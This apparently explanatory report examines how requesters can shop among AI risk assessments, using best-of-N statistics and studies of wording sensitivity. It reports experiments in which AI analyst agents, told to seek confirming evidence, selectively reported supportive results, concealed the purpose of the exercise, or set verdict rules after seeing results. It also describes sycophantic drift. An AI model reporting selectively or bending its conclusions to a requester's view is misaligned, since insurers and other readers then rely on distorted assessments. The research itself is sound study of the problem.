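Variation in wording may account for much of these rates. Yadav and colleagues paraphrased each request in six ways and kept a risk for a group only if it appeared under every paraphrase that produced any risks. They adopted this rule to filter out risks that depend on a particular phrasing, but it can also create conflicts. Suppose a risk applies equally to nine groups and the model names it 95% of the time, whatever the group. The risk has a 74% chance of surviving all six paraphrases for one group, but only about a 6% chance of surviving them for all nine. The method would then report a conflict roughly 94% of the time, even though the viewpoint made no difference. Without a count of how often identical requests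 produce different answers, nobody can tell how much of the conflict is real.

The fraud detection case began with nine groups. The model found no risks for one of them under any paraphrase, so the researchers dropped it from the results, which was sensible for their purpose. A requester who wanted a clean assessment might have kept only that group.

### Newer models are steadier when they choose between gambles

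Some recent work suggests that sensitivity to wording is fading. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) offered models a choice between a sure 5 to 15 tokens (points in a game) and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. By varying the sure amount, the researchers found each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or whether the odds were written as "50% chance" or "5 in 10 times".

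Over five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the certainty equivalent generally became less sensitive to such details. Among the latest models, rewording the gamble moved it by less than 0.01 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Rewording moved its certainty equivalent by 0.86 tokens, and showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the figures measure spread, so larger ones mean less stability.)

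The figures for rewording exclude the 20% of results that varied most. This is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but a prompt shopper would look for the wordings that produced those excluded results.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the larger one. That calculation gives the same result whatever the wording. Wording mattered more in realistic stories where the right rule was less obvious. For some stories, adding a sentence such as "your goal is to maximize" a certain quantity caused most of the shift. Models were much steadier when the story stated a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, perhaps because one rule then determined the answer. An assessment of a new battery has no simple formula, so it may be more like the stories where answers shifted with the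 wording.

Five of nine models gave different certainty equivalents depending on whether they were choosing for themselves, another AI or a human, and they were most cautious when choosing for a human.

The other studies in this section only partly support the idea that newer models are more stable. In the gain-loss study, GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of cases, slightly more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini. In *JudgeSense*, the newest Gemini model was the least sensitive to rewording among the judges the researchers could fully compare, but another recent model, Llama 4 Scout, was the most sensitive.

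Choosing between gambles is also a different task from assessing a risk. In a gamble, the prompt gives the model the probabilities, whereas an assessor has to estimate them from the evidence.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of six models on flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Each model first rated how risky the situation was, then chose how cautiously to act. Most models gave similar ratings when the same situation came up again, and chose similar actions when their ratings were similar. Grok 4 was less consistent at both steps.

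In the drone task, Qwen3-Max assessed risk inconsistently but had a steady attitude to risk. Its risk ratings for identical conditions had a standard deviation of about half their average, yet it chose the same action whenever it gave a similar rating. The tests repeated identical conditions without rewording them, so they provide little evidence about how wording affects any of the six models.

Readers of risk assessments depend mainly on the rating step. An AI underwriter could have a completely consistent attitude to risk, always refusing cover when the estimated risk is above 2% and always granting it below. It would still insure a battery it had rated at 4% if a different wording lowered the estimate to 1.8%.

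## How much bias choosing the best of N assessments can buy

A requester's gain from filing the lowest of several answers depends on how many there are and how widely they vary. If the answers are normally distributed, a short formula gives the average gain.

### The gain from N independent tries

Suppose an assessor's answers to the same request are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s*. The lower of two answers equals their average minus half the gap between them. The gap averages 2*s*/√π, or about 1.13*s*, so the lower answer is on average about 0.56*s* below the distribution's mean.

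For more runs, it is easier to work with the highest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest is below some level *x* only if all N draws are, which has probability Φ(*x*)^N, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw is below *x*. The average of the highest draw is therefore

e(N) = ∫ *x* · N · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(N−1) d*x*

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The curve is symmetric, so the lowest of N answers lies *s* × e(N) below the mean on average.

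| N | e(N) | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The first few runs provide most of the gain. Doubling what a requester gets from 20 runs would take around 6,000.

The growth is slow because extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. The best of N draws lies roughly at the level that one draw in N exceeds. The chance of exceeding *x* shrinks about as fast as exp(−*x*²/2), and setting that equal to 1/N gives *x* = √(2 ln N). The third column shows that this is too high. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper, gives a closer approximation:

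e(N) ≈ √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln N)

where γ is about 0.577. For N = 20 this comes to 1.94, against an exact value of 1.87.

The simple root is still useful as a ceiling. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof that the average gain cannot exceed *s*√(2 ln N), even when the draws are correlated. For any positive *t*, exp(*t* × highest draw) is at most the sum of exp(*t* × each draw), and that sum averages N exp(*t*²*s*²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* shows that the highest draw averages at most (ln N)/*t* + *ts*²/2, which reaches its minimum of *s*√(2 ln N) when *t* = √(2 ln N)/*s*. The bound needs to cover correlated draws because two prompts sent to the same model share that model's severity, so their results are not independent.

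### Skew, heavy tails and a floor at zero

The twenty battery answers have a mean of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The formula would put the lowest at about −0.1%, but a risk estimate can't be below zero. Small estimates also tend to be skewed, with most answers bunched near the bottom and a few much higher.

The exponential distribution is an extreme case of that shape. The highest of 20 exponential draws is on average 2.60 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest only 0.95 below it. With 1,000 draws, the highest averages 6.49 above, while the lowest cannot be more than one standard deviation below. So a requester who wants a high number, such as a claimant seeking damages, gains more than the normal formula predicts, and one who wants a low number gains less. But the lowest of 20 exponential draws averages one-twentieth of the mean, which would cut a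 premium set in proportion to risk by 95% on average.

Picking the most extreme assessment adds even more bias when the scores have heavier tails. If the chance of exceeding *x* falls only as 1/*x*³, the highest draw grows with the cube root of N, so eight times as many runs roughly doubles it. A 1-to-5 rating scale limits the bias, because someone shopping for a low rating can't get below 1.

A common way to handle the floor is to convert each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value. In log-odds, the battery answers have a mean equivalent to 3.9% and a standard deviation of 0.57. The formula gives 1.4% for the lowest of twenty, fairly close to the 1.1% that the company filed. The match is not evidence about real assessors because the battery figures are invented, but using log-odds does prevent the formula from giving impossible answers.

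### Only what changes between tries can be shopped

The variation between assessments of one case comes from the run, the prompt and the model. If the three parts are independent, their variances add:

*s*² = *s*²(run) + *s*²(prompt) + *s*²(model)

A source of variation adds to the requester's gain only if it changes from one try to the next. A requester who reruns one prompt on one model twenty times therefore gains only from the variation between runs.

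The inputs in this example are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose the typical estimate is 10%, which is −2.20 in log-odds, and the standard deviations in log-odds are 0.2 for runs, 0.3 for prompts and 0.4 for models. A run one standard deviation below or above typical then gives about 8.3% or 12%.

The best of 20 reruns has log-odds of −2.20 − 1.87 × 0.2 = −2.57 on average, or a probability of 7.1%. If each try uses a new model, prompt and run, *s* is √(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 0.54. The best of 20 then has log-odds of −3.20, or 3.9%.

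| What changes on each try | *s* | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.20 | 8.1% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Prompt and run | 0.36 | 6.8% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Model, prompt and run | 0.54 | 5.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

Changing everything on each of five tries produces a lower figure than rerunning the same assessment 100 times. But the bottom row becomes unrealistic as N grows, because a requester would soon run out of models that differ much from one another. Twenty tries spread over five models are correlated, so they gain less than the 1.87 × 0.54 that 20 independent tries would.

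The split also affects what the insurer would find by rerunning the filed assessment. When the parts are normally distributed, each contributes to the winning answer's distance from typical in proportion to its variance. Here run-to-run variation accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.29, or 14%. Rerunning the configuration that produced the 3.9% figure would remove only that 14% of the distance, so the reruns would average about 4.5%. The insurer would probably conclude that the assessment was reproducible, although a typical configuration gives 10%.

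The actual sizes of the parts vary widely by task. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on thirteen measures, including climate risk and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33.4% from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32.2% from models reacting differently to particular calls. A requester can't change the call but can exploit the other two-thirds of the variance by switching models.

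Different models' scores for the same call had an average standard deviation of 0.75 times the measure's overall standard deviation. For seven draws e(N) is 1.35, so choosing the most favourable of the seven models would move a company's score by about one overall standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normal, that shift would take a company from the middle of the sample to about the 16th percentile. The models scored a fixed text rather than forecasting anything, but the task resembles many corporate risk ratings. The size of the shift also depends on the measure. For sentiment, differences between calls accounted for 74% of the variance, so choosing among models would move a score much less.

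Run-to-run variation can be small for forecasts. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for the same forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, and differences between the repeats accounted for only about 4% of the variance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found shares between 10.56% and 33.70% on creative tasks. A shopper can still gain from a 4% share, because the gain depends on the standard deviation. The standard deviation between reruns is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2, of the overall standard deviation, so choosing the best of 20 reruns would move a forecast by 0.37 of the overall standard deviation.

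For safety ratings, the choice of judge seems to matter most. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three LLM judges rated 141 responses to test prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in how severely the judges scored in general made up 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Differences in how they scored particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each judge added 12.4%. Wording had almost no effect shared by all the judges. Random variation between runs contributed less than 0.5%, because the overall score averages over many responses and repeats.

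### Pass marks reward shopping most

Many readers of a risk assessment only check whether it meets a limit. Let *q* be the chance that one run passes. One run fails with probability 1 − *q*, and N independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *q*)^N, so the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − *q*)^N

| Chance that one run passes | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
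|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | over 99% | 29 |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 9 |

Values of *q* in this range occur in practice. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had GPT-4o compare pairs of business models, sending identical requests 100 times. The probability that it chose the first of the pair ranged from 68% to 92%, so the probability of the other answer ranged from 8% to 32%. Someone who wanted the other answer would have a 57% to 98% chance of getting it at least once in ten runs.

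Shopping helps the requester more when an assessment has to meet a pass mark than when it reports a number. The average reported number improves very slowly as N grows, while each extra run cuts the chance that every run fails by the same proportion. The requester can also stop at the first pass, which takes 1/*q* runs on average, where *q* is the chance that a single run passes. An answer just under the limit also counts the same as one far below it.

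For the illustrative assessor, a single try with a random model, prompt and run passes an insurer's limit of 5% about 8% of the time. The best of 20 such tries passes 82% of the time. If only the prompt and run vary, taking the best of 20 raises the chance from 2% to 32%. With 20 reruns of a typical prompt on a typical model, the chance is 0.2%, because 5% is almost four standard deviations of run noise below 10%.

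The *q* in the formula must be the value for the particular case, because an average over many cases can be misleading. If one battery in ten always passes and the other nine never do, the average *q* is 10%, but running the assessment twenty times doesn't improve any battery's chance of passing. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that 59% to 95% of the variation in models' results on a coding benchmark came from differences between problems, and the rest from differences between reruns of the same problem. If risk verdicts behave like that, many cases will have a *q* close to 0 or 1.

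### The winner's curse and how to correct for it

Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. Several companies estimate the value of an oil field, and the highest bidder gets it. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner is usually a company that overestimated.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this bias also affects a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one that looks best. Suppose three projects are each worth zero, and the estimates of their value have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is unbiased on its own, the highest of the three will be 0.85 on average, which is e(3), and the decision-maker who picks that project will be disappointed by that amount on average.

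The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, but less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two apart. At one standard deviation, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

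When a requester reruns one battery assessment and picks the lowest answer, the entire apparent reduction in risk is error, because every run estimates the same risk with the same method. Different models and prompts may differ in accuracy, but a requester who picks the lowest answer isn't choosing based on accuracy. Companies that overbid in an auction lose money and learn to bid lower, but a requester who shops for assessments has no reason to stop because someone else bears the loss.

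A reader who knows N and *s* can undo the average effect:

typical log-odds = reported log-odds + *s* × e(N)

With N = 20 and *s* = 0.54, the correction turns a reported 3.9% back into 10%. For the battery, with *s* = 0.57, it turns a reported 1.1% into 3.1%, which is still below the 3.9% average of the twenty answers in log-odds. The correction is right only on average, because the lowest of 20 answers varies with a standard deviation of about 0.53*s*. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 2.3% to 4.2%, so the insurer would still have learned that the battery is probably over its 2% limit.

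*s* has to cover everything the requester varied. An insurer who measured *s* by rerunning one prompt would use 0.2 and correct the 3.9% to only 5.6%. The correction also doesn't remove errors that all the assessments share, and it requires the true N, which requesters who shop have good reason to hide.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian approach, in which the decision-maker combines each estimate with what they expected beforehand and gives noisy estimates less weight. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a recent version reduced the bias better than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. The approach works less well when the decision-maker doesn't know that someone selected the estimate. Suppose the insurer knows that similar products average 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. If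 it treats the filed 3.9% as a single unselected answer, it will arrive at about 6.5%, which is better than accepting 3.9% but still too low.

A reader who has all the results can estimate the correction without assuming a normal distribution. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOTA or Luck?* for public leaderboards, which rank AI models by test scores. They draw a random subset of the test's tasks, find the model that scores highest on it, and record how far that score exceeds the same model's score on the full test. They repeat this thousands of times, average the excess, and scale the average down because each subset has fewer tasks than the full test.

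On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software engineering tasks, the two leaders among 173 models were tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score. A new model took the top score thirteen times in 2025, and seven of those times it led by less than 0.9 points. To check their correction for this luck, they picked winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction requires the losing models' results, which a leaderboard includes, so a reader who receives only one filed assessment can't apply it.

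### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how much favourable bias best-of-N selection produces in AI risk assessments or forecasts. We can estimate the bias from choosing among repeated runs using existing forecasting results, and benchmark studies have measured similar selection effects.

The most useful forecasting data come from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm. It describes a system that searches for news and then estimates the probability of an event. On one set of questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140, where lower is better. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes nine-tenths of the variance between runs from the score, so that variance is (0.1182 − 0.1140)/0.9 = 0.0047 and the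 standard deviation is about 7 percentage points. Another table in the report gives a single-run score of 0.1199, which would make the standard deviation about 8 points.

With a standard deviation of 7 points, the most favourable of ten runs would be about 11 points from the average, and the most favourable of twenty about 13. Choosing the best of twenty could therefore turn a 50% forecast into 37% without changing the system or the prompt. The 7 points is an average over many questions, and the variation is almost certainly smaller for events with a probability of a few per cent, because those forecasts can't fall far before reaching zero. Part of the variation comes from the news search, since each run looks for its own articles.

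A requester might defend the filed run as the best-reasoned one. Alur and colleagues, who had no stake in the answer, tested something close to this by having a language model read ten forecasts and select the best. Its selections had a Brier score of 0.1191, clearly worse than the score of the ten forecasts' simple average. So even an honest search for the best run is a poor reason to discard the others.

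The shape of the e(N) curve holds up in practice, at least in ordinary machine learning. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much researchers gain by training a model with several random seeds, the numbers that control its random choices, and reporting the best result. It measured the gain in AUC, which shows how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over 1,965 datasets, random forests gained 0.012 from the best of 5 seeds, 0.016 from 10 and 0.026 from 100. Dividing each gain by e(N) gives nearly the same standard deviation, about 0.0104, as the formula predicts. Logistic regression gives the same result whatever the seed, so its gain was exactly zero. The size of the gain is less predictable. Another experiment in the same paper found a gain of 0.045 for 10 seeds.

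The best-known case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. To see what chance alone could do, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. That 17-point gap is unsurprising, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and a single pair can't establish the average gain. The paper's simulated gains are harder to use, because it gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

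Messing used 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons to estimate the gain from choosing the best of 27 entries. When one LLM judge with one prompt scored the entries, the gain was 56 points, enough to make one of two equal models appear to win 58% of the time. The gain was 45 points with human voting alone and 32 with a panel of three judges using five prompts each. Messing projects that more comparisons would shrink the gain to 10 points with human voting but only to 41 with the single judge, because extra comparisons don't average out the quirks of one judge and one prompt. These are gains for a developer whose product is being tested, in a ranking based on many comparisons.

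Published scores for other AI systems show signs of selection among prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It compared the scores developers reported with those from a range of reasonable prompts. Most models' reported scores were above the median for those prompts, which a randomly chosen prompt would beat only half the time. The paper points out that developers may simply have reported results from the prompt that worked best during development.

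To test this directly for risk assessment, researchers would need to assess many real cases, running every combination of several models and prompts several times and keeping every answer. They could then draw random sets of 5, 20 or 100 answers for each case and measure how far the lowest in each set falls below the case's average, and whether the two fall on different sides of a limit that insurers or regulators use. Fifty cases, ten models, ten prompts and ten runs of each combination would take 50,000 assessments. Some of the data may already exist. Alur and colleagues ran their system 50 times on each of 1,610 questions, and those 80,500 forecasts would be enough to measure the effect of choosing among repeated runs. Their report gives the accuracy of the averages but not how far the lowest forecast fell below them.

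## Experiments in which a chosen conclusion was obtained from AI analysts

Social scientists now use language models to label texts and analyse whole datasets, and researchers have tested something close to shopping in this work. Some experiments count how often a determined user could have got a chosen conclusion. Others tell the model which conclusion to look for and test whether it produces it.

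### Labelling texts until a result appears

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. She has a language model label each sentence as left-wing or right-wing, then tests whether the parties' shares differ. By convention, the difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least this large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). She has to choose a model and a prompt, and each combination gives slightly different labels.

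Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much those choices matter. They gave 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies to 18 models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses like the one about manifestos. They then ran the same tests on reference labels, mostly from humans, and treated a hypothesis as a true effect if those labels showed a significant difference and as null otherwise.

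They defined two measures for each hypothesis:

- *Risk* is the probability that a configuration picked at random from the reasonable ones gives a wrong conclusion.
- *Feasibility* is 1 if at least one reasonable configuration gives the particular wrong conclusion that someone wants, and 0 otherwise.

Risk applies to an honest researcher, who picks a configuration without knowing what result it will give, while feasibility applies to a shopper, who can try every configuration and report one. The table compares risk and feasibility, and its middle column shows averages over the 18 models.

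| Wrong conclusion | Average risk | Hypotheses where some configuration gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an effect where there is none | 29% | 94.4% |
| Missing a true effect | 39% | 98.1% |
| Reversing a true effect | 8% | 68.3% |

The last row shows that risk is a poor measure of how easily someone could shop for a conclusion. An honest researcher would seldom report a significant effect in the wrong direction, but someone who wanted one could get it for two-thirds of the true effects. Feasibility is calculated for a person who tries every configuration, at least 90 per hypothesis, so it overstates what a few tries would achieve. It also covers only the configurations that the researchers tested, and adding more could raise it but not lower it.

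The correct conclusion was also available for 99.2% of null hypotheses and 96.2% of true effects. So for at least 93.6% of the null hypotheses, some configurations found an effect and others didn't, and two parties to a dispute could each have filed the result they wanted.

Weak models partly explain why a chosen conclusion could be obtained so often. Bad labels are enough to hide a true effect, and purely random labels missed 93% of true effects. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, the share of cases in which a false positive could be produced fell to 69.7%, and the share in which a true effect could be hidden fell to 68.1%.

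Those seven models gave false positives 27% of the time on average, but for about 30% of null hypotheses, all their configurations gave the right answer. As with reruns, cases near the threshold were the easiest to shop. When the reference labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%.

Some of these "false positives" may be real differences that the reference analysis had too little data to establish, since a reference result with a p-value of 0.06 counts as null. This affects the error rates, but not the finding that a requester could get either conclusion.

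### Analysts told what to find

An AI agent can also carry out a whole analysis, from cleaning the data to writing the conclusion. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran such agents 4,946 times on three questions:

- Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? When 29 human teams analysed these data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.
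- Does AI assistance make programmers slower?
- Do people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely?

All the agents working on a question received the same data and had to estimate the same quantity. The researchers used four models, two Claude and two Qwen, and five personas, which are instructions that set the analyst's attitude. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one expected it to be true. A fourth, "confirmation seeking", told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence and present the most supportive analysis as the main one. The fifth added that the agent must do this by any means and keep the purpose of the exercise out of its report.

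Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited each run by reading its full transcript, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected runs with invented results, the wrong quantity or unsuitable statistics, and passed 3,303, or 67%.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the strongest confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one for the television question, and 66 points higher for the programming question. Support rose for all four models. Auditing reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Telling an agent only to expect or doubt the hypothesis had a modest effect, so most of the shift came from the instruction to search.

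Such an agent can try dozens of analyses in one run and report the best. A requester could then truthfully tell the reader that there was only one run, even though the result was picked from many.

### Why valid methods still gave different answers

The auditor rejected 53% and 57% of runs with the two confirmation-seeking personas, against 21% to 23% with the other three. Still, 43% of runs with the strongest persona passed. A requester who can use the same auditor in private could repeat the analysis until a run passes. At that average pass rate, five independent runs have a 94% chance of producing at least one that passes, though it might not support the hypothesis.

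The pass rate also varied by model. With the strongest persona, 52% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the audit, compared with 16% of those by Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet may be the better analyst, or the auditor, which was also Sonnet, may have been more lenient toward work by the same model.

Even a perfect auditor would not remove all of the spread, because several sound analyses of the same data can give different answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents independently estimate six trends in a decade of trading data for one large American stock fund. To estimate how fast trading volume had changed, some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and this choice explained 95% of the variation between their estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year across all agents, but at most a quarter of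 a point among agents that chose the same measure.

Both measures are standard, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject either. A requester could pick the favourable measure in advance and run the analysis once, just as they could pick a lenient model.

Gao and Xiao then gave the agents written reviews by other AI agents and let them revise their work. The estimates stayed almost as far apart as before, and came much closer together only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports. The researchers attribute this largely to imitation, and agreement reached that way is little evidence that the answer is right. The whole experiment cost $1,558, or about $3.50 for each analysis or revision, so the price would hardly deter someone shopping for a conclusion.

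Screening may help little, judging by a rough calculation with the formula from the previous section. If an auditor rejects half of 20 assessments without regard to their results, the requester can still choose from ten. The average gain from selection falls from 1.87 standard deviations to 1.54, which is 82% of the original gain. An auditor that tends to reject the most favourable results would reduce the gain further, as the one used by Bertran and colleagues did to some extent.

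Screening may also reject fewer analyses as agents improve. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), two recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed agents' reanalyses of an economics dataset and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound. The paper compares this with 86% in an earlier study, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). Yet the agents' reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents had searched through alternatives to the original analysis, including different measures of employment. Their choices also seemed to depend on what was sensible, which may be why the reviewers approved the analyses. A reviewer who sees one analysis with a p-value of 0.04 has no reason to be suspicious, because the bunching is visible only across many results.

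Human researchers' results can look similar. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* used agents to study whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, generating many analyses without major errors. About 80% of human researchers' reported analyses used methods that the agents also used, but the human results were concentrated at the extremes of the agents' range of results. Selection could produce that pattern, and so could human preferences for methods that agents seldom choose.

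Reviewers have even less to go on if they see only the written report. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) describe "silent decisions", choices that appear in an agent's code but not in its write-up. Gao and Xiao had agents test alternative analyses for ten studies from a leading management journal, and found that the published texts mostly did not mention the choices that could most easily overturn the studies' conclusions. Balaji and colleagues propose auditing individual choices across many runs instead of passing or failing each run as a whole. This would show readers which choices matter, but not whether the requester picked a sound option because of the result it gave.

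### Stable estimates with changing verdicts

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, a June 2026 study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, seems to contradict these findings. Two agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each analysed the question 20 times per prompt. Their estimates were mostly close to those of human teams and hardly changed with the prompt.

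The written verdicts were less stable. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two of 20 runs. When prompted to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. For Codex, the count rose from three to five, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Claude Code could change its verdict without changing its estimates because even a neutral run produced many estimates, including some that could be reported as supporting evidence. A neutral run made about 53 estimates on average, and about ten of them (roughly 19%) were significant and in the hypothesised direction. With the instruction to select, the share was 26%, with overlapping margins of error.

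The runs differed in how the agent got from its estimates to a conclusion. In 11 of the 20 neutral runs, the agent's plan included a rule for reaching a verdict, for example that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. When the prompt asked for supportive results, only eight plans included one. At least ten of the 12 runs with that prompt and no rule supported the hypothesis, compared with two of the nine neutral runs without a rule. In another run, the agent adopted a rule after seeing its results and declared support because 16 of 18 effects were in the hypothesized direction.

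The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Bertran and colleagues recorded one main estimate per run, and in their confirmation-seeking prompt they told the agent to make the most supportive analysis the main one, so selection affected the recorded estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates from each run, including those that did not support the verdict, so selection was visible only in the conclusion. Similarly, the median of the battery company's twenty answers is 4.0% whichever one it files.

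The prompts also differed. One was a page of instructions that included specific techniques, such as one-sided tests, and the other was a short request. Claude Code's verdicts changed greatly, but this result covers only one agent and one research question, and Codex's results show that another agent may respond differently. In both studies, stating a belief without asking for a search had little effect on the verdict.

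In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) made 480 attempts to have six models analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The output files nearly always had the right columns and plausible values. But the estimated relationship between the number of appointments and the rate of reappointment varied in size and even direction, sometimes at temperature 0, because the models sorted records and handled missing values differently. A requester could have picked a positive or a negative estimate, but most runs found no statistically significant relationship.

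Pressure to confirm a conclusion may affect AI analysts most when evidence is missing. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce published results. A prompt that encouraged them to confirm the findings did not reduce their overall accuracy. But on tasks where the data or code was unavailable and the correct response was to report this, the prompt reduced Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Risk assessors often have incomplete evidence, so this result may be more relevant to them than the overall accuracy.

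### How far the results apply to risk assessment

The findings apply most directly when a risk assessment depends on labelled text. A developer might have a language model label thousands of chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, then test whether a new version produces more harmful replies than the old one. Baumann and colleagues studied this procedure with different texts. If the new version does produce more harmful replies, a developer who wants to report no significant increase may only need to use a model that labels poorly.

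Many other assessments ask for a probability or a rating and involve no significance test. Because the 0.05 threshold resembles an insurer's limit, the experiments better show whether a requester can get past a pass mark than how far a reported probability can move. A risk rating can also fail as Claude Code's verdicts did, with a "low" rating attached to unaltered test results.

Most of the models tested are no longer current. In the labelling experiment, better models made fewer errors. Overall risk, which gives equal weight to null hypotheses and true effects, was about 50% for the smallest models and 31% for the best. The improvement slowed as models grew, but shopping for labels may still be harder with current models.

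For whole analyses, newer models may not help much. An agent that makes fewer mistakes can still produce different answers, and more of those answers will pass review. An agent that ignores requests for a favourable result, as Codex largely did, offers limited protection, because the requester can run it several times and choose a favourable report. Codex supported the immigration hypothesis in three of 20 neutral runs. If that rate holds, a requester who makes ten neutral runs has an 80% chance of getting at least one supportive report without asking the agent for one.

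A bigger difference is that Baumann and colleagues had reference labels, so they could call a conclusion wrong. Bertran and colleagues had none, so their experiment shows that the prompt changed the conclusion but not which conclusion was correct. The insurer has the same problem with a new battery, since there is no fire record to show that 1.1% is too low.

Researchers could still run the test outlined in the previous section, since comparing many configurations' answers with an insurer's limit doesn't require knowing the true risk. But the insurer would have to wait for batteries to catch fire to find out that an assessment was poor, whereas researchers in the labelling studies could expose a poor labeller by having people label a sample of the same texts.

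## How assessors drift toward the requester's view

In the experiments with AI analysts, most of the shift came from an explicit instruction to search for a result. Stating a belief barely moved those agents, which had data to work from, but it often changes the answer on questions of judgement. If the battery company writes "we believe the fire risk is very low" above its request, the model might return 7% instead of 10%. This shift toward the requester's apparent view, with no new evidence to justify it, is sycophantic drift.

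### Why models learn to agree

Developers usually train a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they like better, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the second model. If people tend to like answers that agree with them, this training makes the language model agree with them more often, whether or not they are right. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, credit Mrinank Sharma and colleagues with tracing part of the problem to such preference data.

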